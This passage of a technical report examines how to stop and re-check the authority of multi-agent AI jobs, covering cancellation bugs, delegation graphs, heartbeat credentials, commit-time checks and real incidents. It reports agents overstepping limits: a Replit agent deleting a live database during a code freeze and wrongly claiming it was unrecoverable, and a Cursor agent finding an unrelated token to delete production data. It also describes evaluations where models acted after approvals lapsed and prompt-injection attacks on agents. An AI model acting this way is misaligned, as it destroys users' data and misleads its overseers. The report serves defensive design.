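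All six failed in some form. In the five Python frameworks, the action went ahead when the tool ran on a separate thread, as is common for tools that block while waiting for a reply. Three of the five stopped the same tool cleanly when Khan wrote it as asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools finished after the cancellation.

Time limits gave more varied results. Three frameworks reported a timeout, but the action still happened afterwards. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action was complete. OpenAI's SDK rejects a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, so the developer at least learns of the problem in advance.

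Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each step of a long job so that the job can resume after a crash. Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running step only when the step reports that it is still running. A step that reported regularly received the cancellation and took no further action. An otherwise identical step never reported, and it completed its action after the cancellation.

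These failures usually involve one action per cancelled call, so the 20 sub-agents would complete at most about 20 actions after a cancellation. That is far fewer than 18,000, but one of them could be a payment. Khan's remedy is to send every consequential action through a gate outside the framework, which refuses actions from cancelled runs. The gate blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per write, but it cannot stop an action that reaches a service by another route.

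### A worker that two jobs share

An administrator could try to avoid all this by stopping everything the orchestrator ever started. Zhu and Wang's main counterexample shows why this can also be wrong. In the evening job, suppose a booking agent works for both the employee's orchestrator and a colleague's, and each has approved its work separately. Zhu and Wang call such an approval a root, because a chain of delegation starts from it.

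The employee stops her job after the booking agent has reserved hotel rooms and queued a message under her approval. The administrator receives confirmation that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the orchestrator's token and sees that its process has ended. But revoking that token doesn't remove the message from the queue, so another program can still turn the reservation into a booking that the employee no longer wants.

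Shutting down the booking agent would also end the colleague's work, but leaving it running is safe only if something prevents it from using the colleague's approval to complete the employee's booking. Zhu and Wang call that misuse laundering one root's authority through a shared worker.

### Withdrawing one delegation and keeping the others

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, address the question of which agents should lose access. They draw delegation as a graph in which each arrow leads from an agent that gives authority to one that receives it. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If somebody withdraws a delegation, the agents to stop are

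agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents still reachable after it

In the example, withdrawing the employee's delegation to the booking agent does not stop any agents, because a delegation path from the colleague remains. A rule that stops everything below a withdrawn delegation would stop the booking agent and every agent it had started.

The opposite mistake happens when a chain crosses into another organisation. If the booking agent worked only for the employee and had passed part of the job to a travel company's agent, withdrawing her delegation should stop both. A system that tracks only her employer's agents would stop the booking agent but leave the travel company's agent running.

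Withdrawals made at the same time need to be evaluated together. Suppose the employee and the colleague both withdraw their delegations. Neither withdrawal alone stops the booking agent, because each leaves the other path in place. A program that evaluates each withdrawal separately and combines the results therefore does not stop the agent. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. Real delegation graphs may differ, so 21% is not an estimate of the rate in practice.

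The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid parent, VERA kept the agent and the rule that stops everything below removed it. This follows from the two rules, so it mainly confirms that the software works. A more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one parent, although the researchers designed the workflows themselves. Of 1,960 withdrawals, 880 should have stopped an agent in another organisation, and a cascade confined to one organisation got all 880 wrong.

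In VERA, each organisation signs the delegations and withdrawals it makes, so a service can work out who has lost access without asking a central server. Checking the signatures for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second, and a service does this when a withdrawal arrives, not on every call. VERA doesn't deliver the withdrawals, so the delays described in the previous section still apply. It also assumes that any one approval is enough, so it would give the wrong answer for a payment that needs two approvals.

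To apply such a rule, the system has to record who granted each permission. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before its organisation withdraws the grant to the agent's manager. The export must not run if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may run if the organisation also granted that permission directly. Before the withdrawal, the agent has the same permissions in both cases, so a list of current permissions isn't enough to decide whether the export may run.

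The record can be small. By Choi and colleagues' formula, a system with 21 agents and no limits on who may delegate to whom needs at most 442 bits for each kind of permission. But the record should be kept in a database rather than in an agent's notes. When four AI models had only a short extract of the events, each answered at most two of 16 pairs of cases correctly. When the researchers also gave them the correct decision from a trusted source, each got 15 or 16 right.

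### Credentials that depend on the parent

Even a correct list of agents to stop is useful only if the services act on it. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require sending the services any message. The parent agent regularly signs a short statement called a heartbeat, and its sub-agents' credentials work only with a recent heartbeat. When the parent stops, it signs no more heartbeats, and the credentials soon stop working.

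With Deochake's recommended settings, the steps in the evening job are:

1. The orchestrator has a pair of keys that it uses only for heartbeats. It derives a private key for each sub-agent and issues a credential containing a fingerprint that ties the sub-agent to the orchestrator's heartbeat key. The file service stores the public half of that key in advance.
2. Time is divided into numbered intervals of ten seconds. In each interval, the orchestrator signs the interval's number together with its public key and sends the result to the sub-agents. A heartbeat is 168 bytes long.
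3. When sub-agent 7 wants to read a file, the file service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs the random number, the interval's number and the heartbeat's signature with its own key, and returns them with its credential.
4. The file service works out the current interval from its own clock. If the heartbeat is more than three intervals old, the service refuses the call. Otherwise it checks the orchestrator's signature, the fingerprint in the credential and the sub-agent's signature.

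Suppose the orchestrator signs a heartbeat at 11:00:00 and stops a second later. At 11:00:39 that heartbeat is three intervals old, and the file service still accepts it. At 11:00:40 it is four intervals old, and the service refuses it. In general,

revocation window ≤ maximum heartbeat age + interval + clock error

The maximum age is 30 seconds and the interval is 10, so the window is at most 40 seconds if the clocks agree. If the service's clock is a second slow, the window is at most 41 seconds. In 40 seconds, the 20 sub-agents can make 200 calls.

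Ordinary tokens with a 40-second lifetime would give the same window, but the sub-agents together would have to renew them 1,800 times an hour. With heartbeats, the orchestrator makes 360 signatures an hour, however many sub-agents it has, and the authorization server has no work to do. The file service doesn't have to contact any other system, so the withdrawal works even during a network failure.

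### What the heartbeat tests measured

In Deochake's main experiment, five workers running GPT-4o-mini made tool calls continuously, and Deochake then killed their orchestrator. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the workers made another 175 calls in 44.7 seconds. Counting stopped there, but the tokens had almost an hour left, enough for about 14,000 calls at that pace. With heartbeats, the workers made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none, within the 20 seconds that the settings allowed. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, close to the running example's five, so the whole difference came from how long they could keep making calls.

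A second test used a tree of 49 agents: a root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the services refused all the others within 16 seconds, again under the 20-second limit. The four steps above check only the immediate parent, so alone they would let a coordinator keep its workers running. Deochake says the number of signatures to verify grows with the depth of the tree, which suggests that services check every ancestor. The timing fits this too, since the lowest level lost access no later than the level just below the root.

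Deochake reports that every measured window stayed within its limit, but two of the stress tests contradict this. The stated limit was 8 seconds, but a sub-agent's own sub-agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, and a group of 50 sub-agents took up to 9.04 seconds, apparently with the same settings. A test program that tries a call only at intervals would record the refusal slightly late, which may explain the excess. In the evening job, an extra second allows five more calls.

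The headline result is that heartbeats cut the worst-case window 90-fold, from 3,600 seconds with a one-hour token to 40 seconds. Against a five-minute token, the worst-case reduction is 7.5-fold. The average reductions are smaller, about 51-fold and fourfold respectively, because ordinary tokens leave a window of half their lifetime on average, whereas heartbeats leave 30 to 40 seconds if the orchestrator signs at the start of each interval.

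The OAuth baseline also leaves out introspection, in which each token is checked with its issuer on every call. This would stop the sub-agents almost at once while the network works. Deochake's comparison table gives introspection a window of 15 to 60 minutes, but that is the lifetime of an unchecked token. Deochake objects that introspection "fails open" when the server can't be reached, but an operator can choose to refuse every call instead. Heartbeats are better in one respect, because an outage at the authorization server doesn't stop healthy jobs.

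Deochake also told a worker to ignore all authentication errors. With only a software filter on the model's behaviour, the worker made 20 calls after the withdrawal. With heartbeats, it tried to make 10 calls and the services refused them all. Any credential that the service checks would have stopped it too, so the result supports enforcing access at the service, not heartbeats in particular.

### Refusals by mistake

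A lost heartbeat can also shut out a healthy sub-agent. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals and randomly dropped heartbeats. The last column shows an estimate of the same rate from a simple calculation.

| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate calls refused in the simulation | Calculated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| 30% | 1.24% | 1.20% |

A sub-agent already at work loses access only if it misses four heartbeats in a row. With 10% loss, that happens in about 0.01% of intervals, compared with 0.15% in the simulation. The simulated rate also counts sub-agents that have not yet received their first heartbeat and so have nothing to present. Most of the mistaken refusals at 10% loss therefore probably happen at the start, and a sub-agent could avoid them by waiting for a heartbeat before its first call. Over an eight-hour night, the remaining 0.01%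 would be about 14 of the evening job's 144,000 calls.

In a longer interruption, such as when the orchestrator crashes or loses its connection, all 20 sub-agents stop within 40 seconds, and about 2,800 calls are lost in a ten-minute outage. Deochake acknowledges that this is unacceptable for critical work and suggests sending heartbeats by two routes, allowing a grace period or signing some heartbeats in advance.

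The last two remedies let sub-agents work longer after the orchestrator stops. If the sub-agents already hold heartbeats for the next three intervals, they can continue for up to 70 seconds, which is enough for 350 calls instead of 200. The operator could prevent this by withdrawing the orchestrator's heartbeat key from every service, but that requires the network messages that heartbeats are meant to avoid.

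### What heartbeats cannot stop

The window starts when the orchestrator stops sending heartbeats. An orchestrator that has gone wrong can keep sending them, so heartbeats, like short token lifetimes, don't limit what the sub-agents do before somebody notices the problem. Deochake says this and leaves detection to other systems.

Stopping a single sub-agent is less secure than Deochake suggests. The orchestrator is supposed to withhold the next heartbeat from that sub-agent. But every sub-agent receives the same heartbeat, and nothing in it identifies the recipient, so the stopped sub-agent could use a copy from another. In one of Deochake's distribution methods, the agents forward heartbeats to one another.

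The design also depends on services checking heartbeats. Deochake puts the heartbeat information in extra fields of an ordinary token and suggests a 24-hour lifetime, since heartbeats determine when the token stops working. A service that doesn't recognise those fields would normally ignore them and accept the token for the whole 24 hours, long enough for 432,000 calls. The operator should keep the token's lifetime short until every service that accepts it checks heartbeats.

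*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts that heartbeats can stop a whole tree of agents if Deochake's assumptions about clocks and keys hold. But every agent in that tree has one parent, and the booking agent has more than one. If it held a credential from each orchestrator, it could still finish the employee's booking with the credential from the colleague's orchestrator. Heartbeats also don't stop the queued email or the 6 a.m. export if the programs that send the email and run the export use their own credentials.

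### Accounting for everything the job started

Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with work that services have already accepted. It aims to establish that the employee's approval can no longer cause any new action, while the colleague's work continues.

1. Retire the root. A central ledger records that the employee's approval has ended. After that, nobody can use it to issue a token or delegate further. The same entry fixes the list of services and queues the job could reach, and of messages already sent.
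2. Find the work that depends on it. For each piece of remaining work, the system has a record of which approvals would be sufficient and which one the work is using. If the colleague's approval is sufficient by itself, the system can move the work to it in a single step, without changing what the work may do. If the work needs both approvals, it has to end.
3. Place a barrier at each service. The barrier makes the service refuse any action that relies on the retired approval, even if it accepted the request earlier. It takes time to reach every service, so some actions may still get through after step 1. The service has to produce a signed receipt for each of them.
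4. Account for messages in transit. Every message between services has its own identifier. The sender records that it sent the message, and the receiving side records that it accepted or refused it, or that it expired. The two lists must match item by item.
5. Combine the reports. Each service signs a report, and a verifier concludes that the job has stopped, has not stopped or is in an unknown state.

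Step 4 covers the case where a message is still travelling from the mail service to the booking service. This is easy to miss because the mail service can correctly report that it has sent everything, and the booking service that it has nothing to do.

The verifier reports "not stopped" if it has found any remaining work, even when other services have not replied. If it has found none but some evidence is missing, it reports "unknown". It never counts a missing reply or a timeout as success. Most shutdown tools would be better if they followed the same rule.

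If the barriers take ten seconds to reach all the services, those services can accept up to 50 more calls from the evening job. The protocol doesn't undo these calls, but the final report accounts for every one that causes a protected action, so the employee knows what to correct in the morning.

### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in a local program with no outside services, using harmless records as the actions and a separate process as the worker. In the most useful comparison, the worker already had an action scheduled before anybody tried to stop it. The action still went through in both cases tested when the program cancelled the task, and in the one case tested when it retired the root without a barrier. When the program retired the root and placed a barrier, the service refused the action in both cases. It also refused the action after a restart and when a second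 process was working from old data.

The other cases include missing evidence, messages in transit and the shared worker. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified.

This is good evidence that the program follows the protocol, but there were only a few test cases and the researchers wrote them. The tests don't show how long a shutdown takes with real services or whether those services could supply the evidence.

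The protocol needs a complete list of the places where the job could cause an action, and a barrier at each. If a service offers no barrier, reliable status, expiry time or receipt, the result stays "unknown", possibly permanently. Zhu and Wang prove that no other protocol could do better, because a service with a delayed action waiting would look the same from outside as one without. Such services are probably common, since few of the Microsoft services that ERNW checked supported even pushed withdrawals, which are much simpler than a barrier with receipts.

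### What an operator can do now

An operator can already carry out part of this with systems under its own control. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends a shutdown controller that works from protected records, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules, revokes access and then checks what is left. For the evening job, a sensible order is:

1. Tell the authorization server to issue no more tokens to the orchestrator or its sub-agents.
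2. Disable scheduled tasks and any that start when a signal stops.
3. Stop the orchestrator and the sub-agents, and revoke all their tokens.
4. Remove the job's messages from the queues.
5. Look for running processes, pending tasks and tokens that still work.

If the administrator stops the sub-agents first, the orchestrator may replace them, and any sub-agent that can exchange its own token may obtain a new one while the administrator is revoking the others.

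*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an orchestrator signal its sub-agents to stop when it shuts down, but a crashed orchestrator can't send that signal. Two of its other controls are for sub-agents that never receive the signal. The first is a time limit after which an orphaned sub-agent shuts itself down. With a ten-minute limit, the 20 sub-agents would make at most 3,000 further calls, although a sub-agent under an attacker's control could ignore the limit. The second is a ceiling, set by the platform, on the number of sub-agents and their call rate. A ceiling of 20 sub-agents and 300 calls a minute would not slow the evening job, but it would prevent an orphaned sub-agent from starting more agents and increasing the damage.

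## Checking authority again before each consequential action

Revocation and shutdown apply when somebody has decided to end an agent's access. But an agent can also do something it no longer has permission to do while every token is valid and everyone wants the job to continue. This happens because delegated access usually depends on a single decision, made when the user logs in or the authorization server issues a token.

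Suppose one of the 20 sub-agents pays suppliers. When the job starts at 10 p.m., it reads in the accounts system that a manager has approved a payment of 4,000 euros. At 10:20 the manager learns that the goods arrived damaged and withdraws the approval. The sub-agent, making 15 calls a minute, sends the money on its 400th call, just before 10:27. The payment goes through because the token is valid until 11 p.m. and its scope covers payments. A five-minute token would not have stopped it, because nobody withdrew the employee's access.

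An approval can also outlive the task it was meant for. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes this in OpenAI's Codex. When a user permanently approves a command, Codex stores the beginning of the command as a rule, but not the task, the project or the reason. Later sessions load this rule and run commands with the same beginning without asking the user again, even in another project.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares checking authority when a workflow starts, at each access, and before the results go back to the user. It recommends checking at each access and combining this with call limits, citing Parakhin's simulation. But a call limit would not have stopped the payment if the sub-agent had calls left. The withdrawn approval is a better argument for checking each action.

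### Asking for a decision on each call

In per-action authorization, a service asks whether one particular call may go ahead. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a standard message for this, which the OpenID Foundation made final in January. A policy enforcement point holds the call and sends a description of it to a policy decision point, which applies the rules and answers true or false. For the payment, the message might contain:

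| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The payments sub-agent, acting for the employee |
| Action | Pay 4,000 euros |
| Resource | The supplier's invoice |
| Context | The evening job, 10:27 p.m. |

The first three fields are compulsory. The standard has no field for the task, so an operator has to put it in the context and write rules that use it. If an error prevents an individual decision, the answer defaults to false. The reply can also include a request for a stronger login, which an unattended sub-agent can't provide.

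The decision point must rely on the enforcement point's description of the call. If the agent's own software writes that description, an attacker who controls the software can request approval for one payment and send another. The check is safer in the payment service, which has the actual payment details.

### Checking at the moment of the effect

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) puts the authority check in the framework that runs the agent. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists its capabilities and limits, such as $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. Before every tool call, the framework pauses while a program compares the call with those limits. The program uses no AI model, so the same input always gets the same answer.

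In a test that offered attackers a $5,000 prize, attempts to manipulate the model succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while all 879 attempts under a restrictive policy failed. A policy that refused every call would also stop every attack, so the result is weak evidence without knowing how much legitimate work the restrictive policy allowed. Uchibeke also works for the company that develops the system.

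A check in the framework covers only calls that pass through it. A sub-agent that can run shell commands might start a script that calls the payment service directly. *CONTINUITY* (2026), another design for checking agents' actions, lists browser automation, remote agents and recovery procedures as further ways around such a check.

A check can also come too early. If the decision point approves the payment at 10:27:00.00, the manager withdraws her approval at 10:27:00.02 and the service pays at 10:27:00.05, the decision was correct when made and wrong when used. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, therefore proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks in the same indivisible operation that makes the effect permanent. Five conditions must hold at that moment:

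- The approval is still in force and covers this action.
- The facts it relied on, such as the version of the invoice, have not changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The amount and recipient are the ones approved.
- Nobody has cancelled this part of the job.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of an invoice, and somebody then adds a note about missing goods, which creates version 8. She approves version 8 and then withdraws that approval, but never withdraws her approval of version 7. A service that checks the conditions separately finds an approval in force (the first) and an approval based on the current version (the second), so it pays the invoice even though no approval in force covers version 8.

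If one service stores the approvals and another makes the payments, the system can't check an approval and make the payment in a single operation. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use permit for that exact payment, and the permit expires quickly. The payment service uses up the permit as it pays. The manager can't recall a permit once it is issued, so the payment can still go through after the manager withdraws approval, until the permit expires.

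### How agents behaved when approvals changed

Santos-Grueiro tested whether AI models notice that an approval has lapsed. Each model carried out 18 tasks on local test services and was told to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the model had begun a task, the test program withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. The table counts the runs in which the model made the change anyway when the service itself made no check.

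| Model | Agent not told | Agent sent a notice | Agent able to ask for the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of its requests. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, so most of the failures came from missing information. Only GPT regularly asked for the status when it could. A notice can still arrive after the agent has sent its call, so Santos-Grueiro wants the service to check as well.

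When the service did check, it refused every unauthorized change, as expected, because the test judged changes by the same rule that the service enforced. In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed a bug and tried to publish the result after their approval had lapsed. All 12 attempts succeeded when the approval wasn't checked. None succeeded when it was, but in 11 of those 12 runs the agent published to a separately approved test site instead, as its instructions allowed. An unattended job can therefore continue after a refusal if somebody has given it a permitted alternative.

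The problem also occurs in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. LangChain can pause for a person's approval, but it carries out the approved call without checking whether anything has changed since. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, it made 28 writes that were no longer authorized, and the added check blocked all 28.

### Authorizing a task instead of a tool

Checking each action requires rules to check it against, and OAuth scopes are a poor source of them. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope can permit transfers in general but can't limit permission to "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". More detailed scopes solve only part of the problem, because some amounts depend on facts that nobody knows when the user approves. In the paper's example, a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over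 1,000 dollars.

Their system, PAuth, treats the user's request itself as the authorization:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. An AI model at each bank translates the text into a short program. The model sees only the task and descriptions of the available tools, so a malicious web page can't influence it.
3. Ordinary code extracts from the program the one call that the bank should expect. For Chase, this is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided that the balance is over 1,000 dollars.
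4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed "envelope" that also records which request produced the number.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, repeats the calculation and accepts.

If the agent tries to transfer 301 dollars, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 harmful calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 harmful calls. It let 71 of the tasks through without a question in their original wording. The other 29 left out a detail, such as the time of a dinner reservation. When the researchers added the missing details, PAuth let all 100 tasks through without a question.

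For an overnight job, the 71 figure matters more, because a question to the user at 2 a.m. stops the work. The employee would have to settle such details before going home, although an agent could help by finding the gaps and proposing a fuller text for her to sign. Each service pays separately for the translation, which costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task. If each of the 20 sub-agents has one task and uses three services, the total is at most about $2.30 a night.

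PAuth doesn't replace a commit-time check, because Chase still accepts the old figure if the Citi balance changes between steps 4 and 5. Each service also has to see the text of the task, which may reveal more than the employee wants that service to know.

### Checking what the agent has acquired

A sub-agent may gain new powers when it makes a call to rent a cloud server, open an account or start a remote agent, but the check on that call doesn't show what the new resource can do. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of a task allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated, read-only server. The price, payment and delivery are all correct, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential and internet access.

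In this design, a broker (a program between the agent and the provider) keeps the new resource in quarantine. It queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do and compares that with the task's limits. If the resource is acceptable, the agent receives a reference to it, while the broker keeps the real credential. Each later use needs a single-use permit, which the broker checks again when the action takes effect.

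The limits apply to everything the job holds, so four servers break a rule that allows one, even if they are free. A refund doesn't make room under the limits, because the provider may return the money while the credential still works.

Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 artificial cases. The program accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a second test with real containers (isolated programs on one machine), both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, and no outside provider took part, so the tests mainly show that the program follows its rules. The full sequence of checks took a median of two milliseconds in memory, without network or disk delays.

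Getting the necessary facts from real providers would be harder. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 of them in each of 32 documents, mostly specifications for agent tools and payments. The fact was missing in 1,230 of the 1,248 cases. When they traced the 39 facts for one payment protocol, 13 had to come from the provider, and the system had to derive another 18 itself.

### The cost for the evening job

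Checking every call of the evening job takes 300 checks a minute. If 10% of the calls write something and the operator checks only those, it takes 30 a minute. Shorter token lifetimes add much less traffic. The table shows the worst case after somebody withdraws the employee's access.

| Arrangement | Token issues and checks an hour | Reads still accepted | Writes still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
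| Hourly tokens, no checks | 20 | 16,200 | 1,800 |
| Five-minute tokens, no checks | 240 | 1,350 | 150 |
| Five-minute tokens, writes checked | 2,040 | 1,350 | 0 |
| Hourly tokens, every call checked | 18,020 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are correct only if the decision point is notified of the withdrawal at once and the check is part of the write. If the manager withdraws approval for only one payment, the first two arrangements don't stop that payment, however short-lived the tokens are.

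The most common objection to these checks is the delay they add. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision. At that speed, a sub-agent that makes 15 calls a minute spends 0.8 seconds of each minute on checks, or 1.3% of its time. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, complex rules can take hundreds of milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds, checking every call takes 7.5% of the sub-agent's time, and checking only the write calls takes 0.75%. For this job, the delay is a weak reason to skip checks on writes.

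Santos-Grueiro's full path, with approvals and writes on separate services, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. His headline figure of less than one millisecond is the difference in time between his checker and a simpler one, not between his checker and no check.

The delay matters more for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a second, and the usual ways to reduce it leave gaps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists three: storing decisions without checking whether circumstances have changed, deciding on calls in batches, and skipping checks on calls that seem harmless. Santos-Grueiro's tests show the problem with batches. All five models sent two writes together, both approved for version 7 of a record. The first write created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain made both writes, while the commit-time check refused the second.

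Strict checks also slow down agents that work on the same record. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, and the others had to start again from the new version. The evening job writes every two seconds on average, so such conflicts would be rare unless the sub-agents share a single spreadsheet.

### Settings for reads, writes and irreversible actions

An operator can treat different kinds of calls differently. If Anthropic's 0.8% estimate for irreversible actions holds, the 18,000 hourly calls consist of 16,200 reads, 1,656 reversible writes and 144 irreversible actions. The table lists suggested settings for each group. They suit the evening job, and other work would need different ones.

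| | Reads | Reversible writes | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Opening a product list | Editing a draft | Paying a supplier |
| Token lifetime | One hour if the service receives pushed withdrawals, otherwise five minutes | Five minutes | A permit for one action, valid for about a second |
| Call limit | 1,000 per hourly token, 100 per five-minute token | 20 per token | 1 |
| Check per call | Signature, scope and expiry, without contacting another service | A decision before each write | A decision as part of the action itself |
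| Human approval | None | None, but the employee can review and undo changes in the morning | In advance, for listed recipients and amounts; anything else waits for a person |
| If the checking service is unreachable | Continue until the token expires | Hold the write and ask again later | Refuse |

The call limits are somewhat above a sub-agent's normal use of about 810 reads an hour and seven reversible writes in five minutes. A sub-agent working normally would rarely reach them, but a runaway one soon would. The one-second permit comes from Santos-Grueiro's tests on cloud machines, where one second was long enough for every write to a separate record. Permits may need to last a few seconds when services are farther apart.

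Reads of confidential files should get at least the check in the middle column, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

Approval in advance matters because the job involves about 1,150 irreversible actions in eight hours. For the employee to have no more than ten left to review in the morning, over 99% of the actions must fall within limits she set before going home. If she can't set such limits, the job isn't suitable for running unattended.

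The last row deals with the objection that a checking service is a single point of failure. With these settings, a ten-minute outage delays 300 writes instead of stopping all 3,000 calls, and sub-agents that don't depend on those writes can keep reading.

Allowing writes while the checking service is down would let an attacker switch off the checks by overloading it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a related attack, in which an attacker sends many borderline calls to use up the capacity for full checks. A separate quota for each sub-agent would reduce the damage. Uchibeke's system refuses all calls by default when the service is unreachable. This is right for payments but stricter than necessary for opening a product list.

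### When the rules miss something

A check enforces only the conditions that somebody has written down. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a commit-time check with a single-use code, and acknowledges that it can't enforce a condition it doesn't observe. According to Santos-Grueiro, researchers built a version of his design and ran it against attacks written for *CONTINUITY*, and 44.5% of the effects it allowed were invalid. He objects that they used a different policy and that some of the attacks broke rules his policy doesn't contain. Even if he is right, a check would also allow invalid actions if an operator left out the rule that forbids them.

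AI models can write some of the rules. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model turn each request into a policy before the agent reads any outside material. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy makes the agent list last week's transactions first. The agent may then send money only to a sender on that list, and only in an amount that appears there. If the request refers to something like a to-do list, the model leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list.

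The researchers calculated that these policies would rule out 93% to 95% of attacks by a completely hijacked agent in AgentDojo and 62% to 85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them. When Sapien refuses a call, it sends the agent an explanation instead of asking the user, which suits an unattended job better than PAuth's questions to the user. But up to 38% of the attacks on long tasks remained possible, and the evening job is a long task. A vague request also produces a broad policy.

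### Mistakes that have permission

Even a complete policy allows an action that somebody has approved by mistake. Tiffany and colleagues note that if the employee tells the agent to delete the wrong folder, the deletion is within the task, so Sapien would allow it. Likewise, if the manager never hears about the damaged goods, her approval of the payment is still in force and every check passes.

Authority checks can't catch these errors, so the operator has to limit the harm in other ways. The services can keep deleted files for 30 days, cap each payment, or hold large payments until the next morning. Holding a payment keeps it reversible for a few hours, which gives the employee time to notice the mistake after she wakes up.

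## What recorded incidents show about speed, excess privilege and stolen tokens

With the same stale credential, 20 sub-agents can do 50 times as much as a person who makes six calls a minute, but that doesn't show whether speed caused actual failures. One way to check is to imagine the calls in a recorded incident being made at a person's pace. If the damage would have been the same, speed wasn't the main cause.

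### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which also hosts its users' applications. He told the agent to freeze the code. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Okta presents the case as a failure of authorization at agent speed. It says the agent ran thousands of commands a minute and deleted 1,206 records before anyone could step in. That rate appears to have no other source. Okta assumes an agent performs 5,000 operations a minute, a figure based on the limits AI companies place on calls to their models. Those limits cap traffic to a model and don't measure what an agent does to a database. At the average of 2.5 calls a minute that Zhu and colleagues recorded,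 it would take 2,000 coding agents to make 5,000 calls a minute.

Okta also assumes that one operation in 2,000 needs a person's approval, which at 5,000 operations a minute means a request every 24 seconds. That is another reason not to approve each action by hand, but in Lemkin's case the agent never asked for approval, although he had forbidden changes without his permission.

A slow agent could also have deleted 1,206 records in seconds, because one database command can delete every row in a table. The agent could delete them because it had write access to the live data. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and apparently nothing in the database enforced it. If the platform had removed the agent's write access during the freeze, the command would have failed no matter how fast the agent was.

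Replit recovered the deleted data, according to a report reposted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, although the agent had told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes.

The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch while working in the test environment. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held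 the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent needed only one call to delete the database, so a limit on the number of calls wouldn't have helped. A person who makes six calls a minute makes one every ten seconds, so a person with the same token could have done the same damage in about the nine seconds reported in headlines such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

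The token's permissions explain the case better. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but it could control everything in the account. He says Railway offered no way to limit a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both men agree that the token had far more power than its job required.

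The token's long lifetime also mattered. The token was stored on disk, and one that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

Railway also gave people who deleted a volume in its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but deletions that programs made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

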